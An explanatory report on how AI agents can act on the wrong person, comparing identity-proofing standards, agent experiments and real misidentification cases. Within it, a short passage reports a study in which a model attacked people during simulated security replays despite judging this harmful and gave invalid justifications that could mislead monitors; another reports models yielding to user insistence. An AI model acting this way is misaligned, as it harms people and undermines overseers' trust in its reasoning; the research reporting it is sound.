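Court decisions from before the opinion also still apply. In 2010, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against the credit bureau TransUnion, which had told a customer that a consumer's name matched one on OFAC's list. TransUnion had compared only the names, even though its files showed that the alert was about somebody else. In 2020, another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about TransUnion's matching, but the Supreme Court later reversed that decision on the separate question of who could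 sue.

The three national credit bureaus had already adopted a stricter rule after a settlement with more than 30 states. Since July 2017, they have accepted a public record only if it includes a name, an address, and a Social Security number or birth date. According to the CFPB, they had stopped reporting civil judgments and tax liens altogether by April 2018. Other screening companies kept reporting them, so an applicant's protection still depends partly on which company the landlord uses.

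The Act's accuracy rule applies to businesses that compile reports for others. A landlord whose own AI agent searches court records for his own use is probably not one of them, so Ortiz could have less legal protection from that agent than from a screening company.

### Positive identification in war

US forces generally need "positive identification" before they attack. A rules card that American troops carried in Iraq in 2003 defined this as "reasonable certainty" that the target is a legitimate military target. Soldiers without positive identification were to contact the next higher commander for a decision.

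Military positive identification concerns what a target is, and often doesn't require knowing who it is. An enemy soldier in combat is a legitimate target whatever his name. An AI agent that reports somebody to the police usually does need the right name, and it can have good evidence of a crime without knowing who committed it.

US military documents use the term "positive identification" in more than one way. Joint doctrine on air and missile threats describes it by its methods, such as visual recognition and electronic signals, and gives no level of certainty. Under the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, revised in 2023, attackers must presume in good faith that a person is a civilian unless the information available indicates otherwise. This sets the default when there is no evidence, but doesn't quantify how much evidence is enough.

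Rules for targeting a particular person have sometimes used stronger wording. Presidential rules from 2013 for strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" that the intended target was present. Later presidents revised those rules.

Critics of "reasonable certainty" usually object that it sets no number. One officer could take it to mean 70% and another 95%, and both could sincerely believe they had followed the rule. Nobody can then compare the share of mistaken attacks with the share the rule was supposed to allow. Defenders reply that soldiers can't calculate a probability in combat, and that a number would give a false impression of precision. That argument is reasonable for a soldier with seconds to decide, but much weaker for an agent that can compute a match probability and whose developer can test it on past cases.

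### The standards compared

| Standard | What somebody must show | Who decides | How it expresses certainty | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST assurance levels | The evidence is genuine and belongs to the applicant | The identity provider | Three levels, with numerical limits on biometric errors | No enrollment at that level, but a referee may help |
| Good Practice Guide 45 | Minimum scores on up to five checks | The organization or its identity provider | Four levels in words | More evidence, more checks or a lower level |
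| Two-identifier rule | At least two identifiers fit the patient | Hospital staff | A number of identifiers, but no error rate | Staff must identify the patient before routine care |
| Treasury match guidance | Several similarities with the full list entry | The bank, then OFAC | Words | The bank gets more information or dismisses the match |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Procedures were reasonable | The screening company, then regulators and courts | "Maximum possible accuracy" | The company should leave the record out, and may face a lawsuit if it doesn't |
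| Positive identification | The target is a legitimate military target | The attacker or a commander | "Reasonable certainty" | A higher commander decides |

Most of these standards require more than one identifier, but only the UK guide clearly requires independent sources. An agent's developer should copy that requirement, because two details from one source can both be wrong for the same reason.

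Several standards also require more proof before more serious actions. NIST and OfDIA set different levels of proof, hospitals add a pause before surgery, and the 2013 rules on strikes replaced "reasonable" certainty with "near" certainty. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is an exception because its wording is the same for a small unpaid debt and a murder conviction. A screening company could therefore comply with the Act and still use too low a threshold for the most serious records.

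All six give people some reason to stop when the evidence is weak, but stopping can also do harm. If an identity provider turns away a genuine applicant, that person may lose access to a benefit, so NIST provides for referees. If a screening company leaves out a doubtful record, the applicant loses nothing and the landlord bears the risk. An agent's developer needs to work out who would be harmed by inaction before deciding what the agent should do when unsure.

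### Searching for somebody who is absent and unaware

The two digital identity standards assume that the person is taking part and wants to be recognized. Ortiz can show his passport or return a code, but the man in the court record can't do either because he doesn't know anybody is asking about him. An agent that looks up strangers therefore can't use the strongest checks in these standards.

A person who takes part also finds out when something goes wrong. An applicant rejected by an identity provider can complain the same day, but someone an agent has confused with a namesake may never learn why a landlord stopped replying. Notices like NIST's would partly solve this, but the agent has to choose the address carefully. To ask Ortiz about the court record, it should use the contact details on his rental application. The details in the court record may belong to the other man, who would then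 receive a message about Ortiz's application.

The sanctions, consumer-report and military standards are closer to an agent's situation, since they often concern people who are absent and unaware. Unlike the others, these three describe certainty only in words, so a developer can't take a threshold from them and has to set one by weighing the harm of a wrong match against the benefit of a right one.

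Their procedures are easier to borrow. The landlord's agent would follow OFAC's fourth step by requesting the full birth date when a record matches Ortiz only on name, birth year and city. If the court couldn't provide it and Ortiz couldn't settle the question, the agent would leave the record out of its summary, as the CFPB asked screening companies to do in its opinion.

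## Stopping, asking and re-checking before the action

A 95% threshold for refusing a tenancy has an effect only if ordinary code checks the match probability against it after the agent chooses an action and before that action takes effect. Suresh Babu and Indukuri call this check an action gate.

### How an action gate works

The steps below follow their design, using the request to email Alex about the launch.

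1. Name the required targets. Each tool has a list of the things it can't run without. An email tool needs a recipient, and may also take a thread and attachments. The name "Alex" doesn't count as a recipient until the agent has tied it to one person's record.

2. Collect the candidates. The search should return too many people rather than too few, because the later steps can rule a candidate out but can't add one.

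3. Score each candidate from 0 to 1 on how well they fit the request.

4. Require a minimum score and a margin. If $s_1$ is the best score and $s_2$ the second best, the agent may go ahead only when

$$s_1 > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad s_1 - s_2 > \delta,$$

where $\tau$ is the minimum and $\delta$ is the margin.

5. Record the evidence for the choice, such as Chen's email address, team and recent messages about the launch. The record should also explain why the agent rejected Kumar, so that somebody can check the decision later.

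6. Act, ask or defer. The tool runs if every required target has passed. Otherwise the agent asks the user a question based on how the candidates differ, or leaves the action undone and explains why.

The margin matters when two people both score well. If Chen scores 0.93 and Kumar 0.91, a minimum of 0.9 alone would let the agent email Chen, but a margin of 0.1 would stop it. Calibrated match probabilities hardly need a margin. Only one of the two can be the right Alex, so if Chen's probability is above 95%, Kumar's must be below 5%. The margin is mainly useful when scores look like probabilities but aren't. Neither condition helps if the search left out the second Alex, because there is no other score to compare with the first.

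### What the gate prevented and what it cost

In June 2026, Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested two versions of the gate against four methods without one. They ran each method on 60 invented office tasks with five models, for 300 runs per method and 1,800 in total. The table gives percentages of runs.

| Method | Acted on the right target | Acted on a wrong target | Asked or held back |
|---|---|---|---|
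| Act at once | 74.0 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| Show only tools relevant to the request, then act | 75.0 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Show only tools needed for the next step, then act | 74.3 | 25.7 | 0.0 |
| Retrieve a list of candidates, then act | 74.0 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| Gate with a minimum score and margin | 31.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Gate that also requires recorded evidence | 26.0 | 0.0 | 74.0 |

Giving the agents a list of candidates made no difference in Suresh Babu and Indukuri's tests, although a full list sharply reduced wrong actions in Zhao and colleagues' tests. This is probably because Suresh Babu and Indukuri told their ungated agents to act, while Zhao and colleagues let theirs ask.

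The ban on asking explains much of the 26%. Five of the 60 tasks had no single right answer, such as an instruction to delete "the old launch plan" when several old plans existed. An agent that has to act will always fail such a task. These five tasks account for about 8 of the 26 percentage points. Eight tasks that depended on dates or times account for another 13, typically because the agents picked the wrong launch event from a calendar. When people or things shared a name, the agents chose wrongly in 20% of runs, which is probably the most useful figure for wrong-person actions. All these rates depend on the mix of tasks, and the researchers designed the tasks to be confusing, so the rates don't show how often office agents make such mistakes.

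The zero error counts are limited evidence because the first gate let the agents act in only 95 of its 300 runs. Even if the runs were independent, 95 actions without an error would rule out only error rates above about 3%. The gate also relied on prompts telling the models to compare the candidates, not on a calibrated score. The study therefore shows what happens when agents are allowed to stop, but doesn't test any particular minimum or margin.

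The first gate also stopped the agent needlessly more often than one of the study's measures suggests. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but they looked for them only in tasks with no ambiguity. In 60% of its runs, the gate kept the agent from acting even though the task had one right answer that the agent could have worked out. Compared with acting at once, the gate prevented 26 wrong actions and 42 right ones in every 100 runs. It is worth using if a wrong action does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good, which is true of sending private documents but not of opening a contact card.

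Many of those 42 tasks could still succeed once the user answered a question. The study ended each run at the question, so it can't show how many would.

### Losing track of the right person

An agent may also have to act on the same person or account several times in one task. In one test, the user asks for the Northwind Global account, has the agent add a note to it and change its renewal date, and then says "Email that account's owner a summary." Dana owns Northwind Global, and Sam owns another account called Northwind Labs. If the agent confuses the two accounts, it will email Sam.

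In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) ran 200 such tasks on eight models in July. They distinguish drift, where the agent starts with the right target and later acts on another, from propagation, where it starts with the wrong target and keeps using it.

Agents drifted to a wrong target in 18% of the runs that began with the right one. In runs with at least three scored actions, the error rate was 3% for the first two and 28% for the third. One cause is that later instructions leave out the detail that identified the target. A user might ask for the "customer-facing" Weekly Sync, one of four meetings with that name, and from then on say only "it".

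A simple remedy is to lock in the first choice, so that every later step uses the same ID. This eliminated drift. To see what a lock does when the first choice is wrong, the researchers planted a false note in each agent's history that named the wrong record as the one the agent had already identified. They then compared several safeguards, each over 1,280 runs.

| Safeguard | Wrong actions | Questions counted as unnecessary | Runs with no mistakes |
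|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Lock on the first choice | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0.0% |
| Fresh check by the same model | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| Fresh check by a small second model | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |
| Comparison with the known right answer | 180 | 2,400 | 18.8% |

The lock tripled the number of wrong actions, and the second model's check cut it by 79%. Some increase was inevitable because the lock already held the wrong ID, but the size of the increase depends on how often agents recover without a lock. Claude Opus 4.5 took 52 wrong actions without a lock and 442 with one. In tasks like the Northwind example, wrong actions by all the models rose from 61 to 1,011, because the wrong account also led to the wrong owner.

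A lock prevents drift by stopping the agent from choosing again, so the agent also can't correct a mistake. A fresh check goes back to the original request. The checking model received only that request's description of the target and the list of candidates, so the false note in the agent's history couldn't influence it.

Having a fresh copy of a model check each choice seems to matter more than having a different model do it. The checker was Amazon's Nova Micro, a small model that took 208 wrong actions as an agent without safeguards, more than any other model. Nova Micro took one wrong action when a fresh copy of itself checked its choices.

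A real mistake may be harder to catch than a planted one. If an agent picked the wrong Alex because the request was misleading, a second model that reads the same request may pick him too. In the experiment, when the checker marked a request as ambiguous, the program went ahead with the agent's choice. When the checker picked a different person, the program switched to that person without confirmation. If the action could harm a person, the program should stop in both cases.

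A developer can combine the two safeguards by having the program keep one ID for routine steps and repeat the check from the original request before each consequential action. If the result doesn't match the stored ID, the agent asks the user.

### Why the tool should enforce the check

An agent can also miss contradictions in a customer's details. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 93 retail tasks in which the customer's email address belonged to an account under a different name. The instructions required the email address, name and zip code to be consistent with each other before the agent revealed or changed anything. A model passed if it pointed out the conflict and kept the account's data safe.

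Success ranged from 12% for gpt-oss-120b to 73% for Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-5.1 at 51%. The models did about as badly when the conflict was obvious ("Lee Jack" giving an email address containing the name Maria Sim) as when it was subtle (an address containing the similar name Lim Jack). Their success also didn't depend on whether the customer made one simple request or several complicated ones.

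Every task contained a conflict, so a model that objected to every customer would have passed them all. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a cautious model would turn away genuine customers. It also didn't include the newest Claude and GPT models, which followed up signs of a second person much more reliably in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

Lyu and colleagues advise companies to enforce identity and permission checks in the tool, or in the interface behind it, rather than rely on the model. For example, a tool that closes accounts could require a name and birth date as well as an account number, and refuse to run unless all three belong to the same customer. The program should take the name and birth date from the customer's own message or login, because an agent that has opened the wrong Maria Lopez's record can copy them from that record, and they will match.

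A strict check will also block a customer whose surname changed when she married. The tool should send her case to a person who can look at other evidence, because letting the model decide that the mismatch is harmless would bring back the original problem.

The tool also has to check whether the agent may take the action at all, because knowing that an action would harm a real person does not by itself restrain an agent. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In these replays, Claude Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

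### Asking a question that separates the candidates

Before an agent asks a customer a question to identify her, it can look through the fields it holds for one in which every candidate has a different value. Suppose three customers are called Maria Lopez, and each is equally likely to be the one the agent is talking to. Two live in Phoenix and one in Tucson, and all three have different birth dates. Asking for her birth date will always identify her, but asking for her city will do so only if she lives in Tucson, which is one time in three.

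The customer should supply the identifying detail herself. If the agent asks "Are you the Maria Lopez who lives on Park Avenue?", some customers who aren't that person will say yes because they are in a hurry or misheard. If one in five wrong customers would do so, a yes multiplies the odds that the agent has the right person by at most 5. With the invented figures used earlier, a matching full birth date that she supplies herself multiplies those odds by about 17,700.

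An answer should change the agent's mind only if it contains new evidence. In another part of Lyu and colleagues' benchmark, an assistant finds two phone numbers for a contact, one of them marked "Not in Use". Some models, including GPT-5.1, first rejected the old number, which may now belong to a stranger, but accepted it when the user kept insisting.

Who the agent should ask depends on what it doesn't know. The employee who asked for an email to Alex knows which Alex she meant. The landlord doesn't know whether the court record the agent found belongs to Ortiz, but Ortiz does. He also has a reason to deny that it is his, so his denial is evidence but not proof. Suppose that 30% of people would deny a record that was really theirs, and 99% would deny a stranger's. A denial would then lower a match probability of 27% to 10%, but one of 99.3% only to 97.6%.

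At 97.6%, the record would still meet the landlord's 95% threshold, so the agent has good reason to keep talking to Ortiz after a bare denial. He might say that his middle name is Luis, or that he lived in Tucson at the time. The agent can check such claims against the court file, which could settle the matter either way. The agent should therefore show him enough of the record for him to explain what is wrong with it.

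### Known channels and reversible first steps

When an agent confirms a request, it should use contact details the company already has. If a caller wants to change the email address on an account, the agent should send a code to the old address to check whether the caller has access to something that belongs to the account holder, because a code sent to the new address proves only that the caller controls that address.

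When the agent texts a code to confirm a request, the requester should have to return the code before the agent acts. Suppose Maria Lopez asks to close her account, and the agent pulls up the account of a different Maria Lopez and texts a code to the number on file. The other Maria gets the text, so the requester has no code to return and the account stays open. A text that says "Reply YES to confirm" is less safe, because the other Maria could reply yes to a message she doesn't understand, and the agent would take that as permission.

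A message sent to a phone number or email address on file can still reach the wrong person. Families share phones, people give up old numbers, and a former partner may still read somebody's email. Before closing an account, a company could require a login as well as a code sent to the customer, and have another way to help customers who have lost access to both.

The agent can also begin with a step that is easy to undo, much as Tepping's magazine publisher used provisional matches. It can save an email as a draft or move files to a folder where the owner can recover them.

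A pause reduces the harm only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose that wrongly deleting an account does 99 times as much harm as a correct deletion does good, which puts the identity threshold at 99%. If the company notifies the account holder and waits 30 days before deleting anything, and nine in ten wrongly affected customers object in time, the expected harm falls to about a tenth and the threshold to 91%. Without the notice, the customer may find out only when the data has gone, so the threshold should stay at 99%. For private information, the pause has to come before the disclosure.

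### Hospital trials of identity checks

Hospitals have measured how well several of these safeguards work on people. Doctors and nurses sometimes enter an order in the wrong patient's record. A team led by Adelman found a way to count many of these mistakes automatically, by looking for orders that somebody cancels within 10 minutes and then enters for a different patient within the next 10.

Columbia University's *Our Impact* reports that the program found 58 such orders per 100,000, or more than 5,000 in a year at one large medical center. When researchers phoned the staff involved, 76% of the cases turned out to be wrong-patient orders. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year for an average hospital. A developer who relies on complaints to count an agent's wrong-person actions could underestimate them just as badly. The automatic count is also incomplete, because it includes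 only orders that staff cancelled quickly and misses the most dangerous mistakes, which are the ones nobody noticed.

Adelman's team then ran a randomized trial with three groups of staff. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age before placing an order and had to click to confirm them. Another had to type in the patient's initials, gender and age. The third had no extra check. Clicking reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and typing reduced them by 41%.

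The effect of typing seems to hold in other hospitals. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes an eight-week project in which errors fell 35% after a similar check was introduced, although there was no randomized control group. The check took about 4 seconds for staff who were used to it, and 6.6 seconds in Adelman's trial. At 58 errors per 100,000 orders, a 41% reduction prevents one error for about every 4,200 orders. If every order needed its own 6.6-second check, preventing one error would take almost eight hours of staff time.

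Typing the patient's initials would be very little extra work for an agent, but the check might not work. It makes a busy doctor stop and think about which patient she means, while a language model can copy the initials from whichever record is open. The equivalent for an agent is the fresh check, which identifies the target again from the original request.

Some safeguards help without adding a step. Many hospitals used to register newborns under names like "Babygirl Jackson". When one intensive care unit added the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. Photographs in the record may help too. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of a wrong-patient order at a children's hospital system when the record had a photograph. *Association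 of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* also found fewer errors, across 2.6 million orders. Patients with photographs may differ from those without in ways that these studies couldn't fully adjust for. Still, an agent can easily show "Alex Chen, launch team" instead of "Alex" wherever a user approves a message.

The largest improvement came from a laboratory. *Reduction in Hospital-Wide Clinical Laboratory Specimen Identification Errors following Process Interventions* describes a hospital that became stricter about which blood and other samples it accepted, and later added barcodes and other systems for identifying patients. Over ten years, its rate of identification errors fell by about 97%, from 0.0511% to 0.0015%. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The result still fits Lyu and colleagues' advice, since a laboratory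 that refuses badly labeled samples doesn't depend on anyone's attention at the bedside.

### Human review with independent evidence

Many companies have a person approve an agent's most serious actions. This protects less than it seems to if the reviewer sees only the agent's proposal, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestions even when they are wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias.

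The hospital trial tested something slightly different, because the staff were checking their own choice of patient. But it compared approving an identity on the screen with having to supply it, and the group that approved it did worse. A landlord who clicks "approve" under a screening report is doing the same thing as that group.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refusals and 50 of them rest on a namesake's court record. If a click catches 16% of the errors, as in the hospital, 42 wrongful refusals remain. If making the landlord type in the applicant's details catches 41%, about 30 remain. Having a reviewer get the full birth date from each court file instead should prevent nearly all 50.

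Reviewers should also form their own view before they see the agent's. As in the fresh check, they can start with the original request and the full list of candidates, choose one or none, and only then see the agent's choice. If they must see the agent's reasoning, the evidence record should put conflicting details next to matching ones, with a link to each source.

The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for the sources. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were simulated, and they warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A fluent argument that two records belong to one man could easily mislead a reviewer in the same way.

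A company can test its reviewers by adding cases to their queue where it knows the agent has the wrong person, while making sure that approving one has no real effect. If the reviewers approve 60 of 100 such cases, they are catching only 40% of errors of that kind. Most of the added cases should involve namesakes, as in tests of the agent itself.

Reviewers also need enough time to look at the evidence, and the authority to say no. If a case reaches its deadline without a decision, the program should not take a serious action, because going ahead by default would mean that cases get the least review on the busiest days.

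## What happened when wrong matches were acted on

Before 2009, US airlines checked their own passengers against the government's terrorism watchlists without having to know anyone's birth date or sex. Each airline had its own method, and some worked better than others, according to *Terrorist Watchlist Nominations and Screening Processes*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Travelers could run into trouble because their names resembled one on a list. Senator Edward Kennedy told a Senate hearing in 2004 that airline staff had repeatedly stopped him for this reason.

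Nobody knew how many people this affected. Agencies could sometimes rule out a match by comparing birth dates, but they didn't count how often they did, according to GAO's 2006 audit, *Terrorist Watch List Screening*. A rough indication is that more than 30,000 passengers had asked the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to clear their names, according to *Thousands wrongly on terror watch list*, American City & County's article on the same audit.

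### Adding a birth date to the watchlist check

In 2009, TSA began to take over the matching through Secure Flight. The rule that created the program, TSA's *Secure Flight Program* (2008), requires passengers to give their full name, birth date and gender. The draft rule had made the last two optional. The airline sends these details to TSA about 72 hours before departure and gets back one of three instructions: issue a normal boarding pass, mark the passenger for extra screening, or issue no pass yet. In the last case, the passenger must go to the airport and show government identification with a full name, photograph and birth date. The airline can then send TSA the details from the document, and sometimes a physical description, and TSA decides again.

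If 1,000 passengers share a listed man's name, there is only about a 5% chance that at least one of them also shares his full birth date, using the invented frequency used for Ortiz. Checking gender as well adds little, because a first name usually indicates it.

A passenger's birth date helps only if the watchlist entry also has one. Some entries contain only partial details, and TSA told GAO that it didn't compare passengers with the whole watchlist because those entries could match many more innocent travelers.

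A TSA official told Federal News Network that more than 99% of travelers who supply all the requested details will be cleared. If two million such travelers flew in a day, up to 20,000 might still not be cleared. GAO's 2014 audit *Secure Flight* found that TSA lacked timely and reliable information on its known matching errors, so it is hard to tell how many mistakes remain.

US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent about 20,000 inquiries to the government's redress program for travelers between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 of these concerned the watchlist, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, published in August 2025.

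| Outcome of the inquiry | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the person's watchlist status | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Not on the watchlist, but mistaken for somebody who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the watchlist | 9 | 3% |

Among these people, the government removed about four from the watchlist for each one it had mistaken for somebody else. A removal doesn't prove that the original listing was a mistake, because circumstances can change. The figures also leave out everyone who never complained.

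### Rahinah Ibrahim and the wrong boxes

Checking a birth date doesn't prevent errors when the government has the right person but the wrong information about her. In November 2004, an FBI agent filled in a watchlist form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. He checked the wrong boxes and put her on the No Fly list by mistake, according to an appeals court opinion that the Justice Department has published.

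On January 2, 2005, authorities detained Ibrahim at San Francisco's airport. They later let her fly, but the government revoked her visa and she could not return to the United States. She sued in 2006. The agent admitted the mistake at the trial, which began in December 2013, and the government conceded that she was no threat, according to Midpage's *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*.

Ibrahim really was the person in the record, so even a perfect matching program would have stopped her every time. Finding the error required asking why she was on the list, and getting the answer took a lawsuit and nine years.

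By then, the listing had spread to other agencies' databases and, through them, affected Ibrahim's visa, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), trial judge Alsup ordered the government to trace the mistaken entries through its databases and remove or correct them.

### A terrorism alert on a car buyer's credit report

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer. The dealer got a credit report with information from the credit bureau TransUnion. The report described his name as a "potential match" for one on the Treasury's sanctions list, and the dealer refused to sell to him.

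TransUnion had compared only first and last names, according to Midpage's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. Other credit bureaus checked other details too, according to the consumer group Public Citizen's *Trans Union v. Ramirez*. A match on name alone is very weak evidence, as it was for the bank customer who shared an accused man's name. If 1,000 Americans share a listed person's name, the chance that each is the listed person is at most about 0.1% on average.

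Calling the match "potential" didn't protect Ramirez. A car dealer faces penalties for selling to a listed person but loses only one sale by turning away an innocent customer, so even a slight suspicion may be enough to make the dealer refuse. Similarly, a landlord with 20 other applicants can choose somebody else if an agent tells him that a court record "may" belong to Ortiz.

When Ramirez asked to see his file, TransUnion told him about the alert in a separate letter. Its mailings didn't explain how people could challenge an alert, according to Public Citizen. TransUnion removed the alert from his file after he sued.

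The lawsuit covered 8,185 people with similar alerts. An appeals court allowed all of them to recover damages but reduced the punitive damages from $6,353.08 to $3,936.88 each. TransUnion (2020) included the appeals court's opinion in its petition to the Supreme Court.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that 1,853 people could sue TransUnion over its failure to ensure accuracy, because it had sent reports containing their alerts to other businesses. The other 6,332 people in the group couldn't, because nobody outside TransUnion had received their alerts during the period covered by the case. According to a summary by Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases, the risk that TransUnion might send those alerts later wasn't enough.

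Four of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the people whose reports had stayed inside TransUnion were harmed too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, reported that the later settlement covered only people whose alerts had gone to another business.

The ruling was about who can sue in federal court, not whether matching by name alone is acceptable. But it means a US company may face little risk of damages for a false match that stays in its files. Developers still have reason to correct such matches, because any of the 6,332 people could have had Ramirez's experience the next time they applied for a loan.

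### Voters flagged as noncitizens

U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) runs the federal SAVE system, which was originally used mainly to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025, the Trump administration expanded it so that states could check the citizenship of everyone on their voter rolls. Since May 2025, agencies have been able to search it with a Social Security number, name and birth date, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that has criticized the changes.

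These three details are usually enough to find the right person. Many of the known errors happen because the government's records don't show that the person is a citizen, so the system can find the right person and still be wrong about them, as happened with Ibrahim. According to The Washington Times (2026), USCIS says the most common cases include people who were born abroad as citizens but never got an official record of their citizenship, and children who came as permanent residents and became citizens automatically.

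By December 2025, the government had checked 47.5 million voter records. Harmeet Dhillon, a Justice Department official, said the search had found "several thousand noncitizens". When reporters asked whether these were confirmed or only possible noncitizens, the Justice Department declined to comment and USCIS didn't answer the question, according to NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025). By May 2026, the system had checked at least 67 million registrations and flagged tens of thousands, according to AP's *Critics fear a midterm purge* (2026).

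Nobody has published a national count of citizens wrongly flagged as noncitizens. In Texas, reporters found at least 87 in 29 counties, and county officials suspected there were more, according to The Texas Tribune. All three voters flagged in Duval County were citizens, as were more than half of those flagged in Boone County, Missouri.

The accuracy rate that USCIS reported to Congress fell from 99% to 98% after the expansion. That rate covers only the manual checks that officials make when the system flags somebody who claims to be a citizen, so it doesn't measure what share of the people flagged by the first automatic search are noncitizens.

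Even a very accurate first search could flag more citizens than noncitizens. If it wrongly flagged one citizen in 5,000, it would flag about 13,400 citizens among 67 million registrations. If the rolls also contained 10,000 noncitizens and the search found every one, 57% of the people it flagged would be citizens. This is because noncitizens are rare on the rolls, just as actual double voters were in the Crosscheck case.

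How officials handle flags matters as much as how many flags there are. The Texas secretary of state's office told counties to ask flagged voters for proof of citizenship and to remove those who didn't reply. But when no reply comes, a county can't tell a citizen who has moved or thrown the letter away from a noncitizen who ignored it. If 30% of the 13,400 citizens in the example didn't reply, about 4,000 would lose their registrations.

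USCIS also asks agencies to complete further checks when the system prompts them. It has taken steps to explain this to election offices, but there is little public information on how well those steps have worked, according to the Brennan Center.

### Why a face search nearly always finds somebody

A face-search program turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person usually give similar lists. To search for a suspect, it compares the suspect's picture with every picture in a database and ranks them by similarity score. Some picture always comes first, even if the suspect isn't in the database. The more people the database contains, the more closely the best-matching stranger is likely to resemble the suspect.

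A developer can set a similarity threshold so that the program reports nobody who scores below it. The next table uses invented figures to show what this might do over 1,000 searches. The right person is in the database in half of them, and the program reports only its top result.

| Lowest score reported | Right person named | Stranger named | Nobody named | Share of named people who are right |
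|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 450 | 550 | 0 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 440 | 200 | 360 | 69% |
| 0.7 | 400 | 10 | 590 | 98% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 0 | 800 | 100% |

Like other similarity scores, the minimum isn't a probability. In the third row the minimum is only 0.7, but 98% of the people named are the right people.

Detectives have a reason to want a low threshold or none, because a blurry picture can get a low score even when compared with the right person. A list of possible suspects can also be useful if somebody investigates each one properly.

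### Angela Lipps

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a bank fraud involving a fake ID. Clearview AI, a commercial face-search program, returned Angela Lipps of Tennessee as a potential match for the photograph on the ID, according to IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error*. Detectives compared her with the person in the bank's footage and decided that her facial features, body type and hairstyle were similar, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Facial Recognition Error Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Months*. They then got a warrant for her arrest.

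US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on July 14, 2025, while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail before officers took her to North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Bank records showed that she was more than 1,200 miles away when the crimes took place, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. Prosecutors dropped the charges after she had been in jail for more than five months.

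Fargo police later acknowledged "a few errors" and promised changes, but didn't apologize directly, according to Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. The admission came eight months after the woman's arrest, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

The detectives' comparison mostly repeated the search, which had already picked Lipps for her resemblance to the suspect. If one woman in a million looks similar enough to convince a detective, a database of 100 million women would hold about 100 innocent women who could have passed the same check.

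The bank records could have ruled out Lipps even if she looked exactly like the suspect. Before asking for a warrant, police could have looked for evidence of where she had been. Even a check that took several days would have been a short delay compared with months in jail.

### Detroit's rules for face searches

The ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists people besides Lipps whom US police wrongly arrested after relying on face searches, including Porcha Woodruff in Detroit in 2023 and Trevis Williams in New York in 2025. Such lists can't show how often searches lead to a wrongful arrest, because they contain only known cases and nobody knows how many searches police have made.

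In one of the earliest known cases, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for stealing watches. A face search had matched a still from a store's security video with his old driver's license photograph. A security contractor then picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had seen the thief only in the same video.

The ACLU, a civil liberties group, sued on his behalf in 2021, and the city settled in 2024. Under the settlement, Detroit police can't arrest someone based only on a face search or on a photo lineup that follows directly from one. They need independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before putting that person in a lineup. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit earlier cases in which police used it to get arrest warrants.

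The lineup rule is the most useful one for developers of AI agents. A face search finds people who resemble the suspect, so a witness may well pick the person it found, even if that person is innocent. The witness's choice then looks like independent confirmation, though it rests on the same resemblance. Under Detroit's rule, the resemblance that the Fargo detectives saw would not have been enough for an arrest.

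### Live face matching in London

London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras in public places to compare the face of everybody who walks past with a watchlist. The program alerts nearby officers only if the match score is high enough. The table shows the first four deployments in the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), all of which used an alert threshold of 0.64.

| Place | People on the watchlist | Faces seen | Alerts | Arrests | Alerts with no action |
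|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilford | 16,843 | 18,285 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Harrow | 16,834 | 15,810 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| Harlesden | 16,846 | 5,940 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hammersmith | 16,844 | 20,955 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

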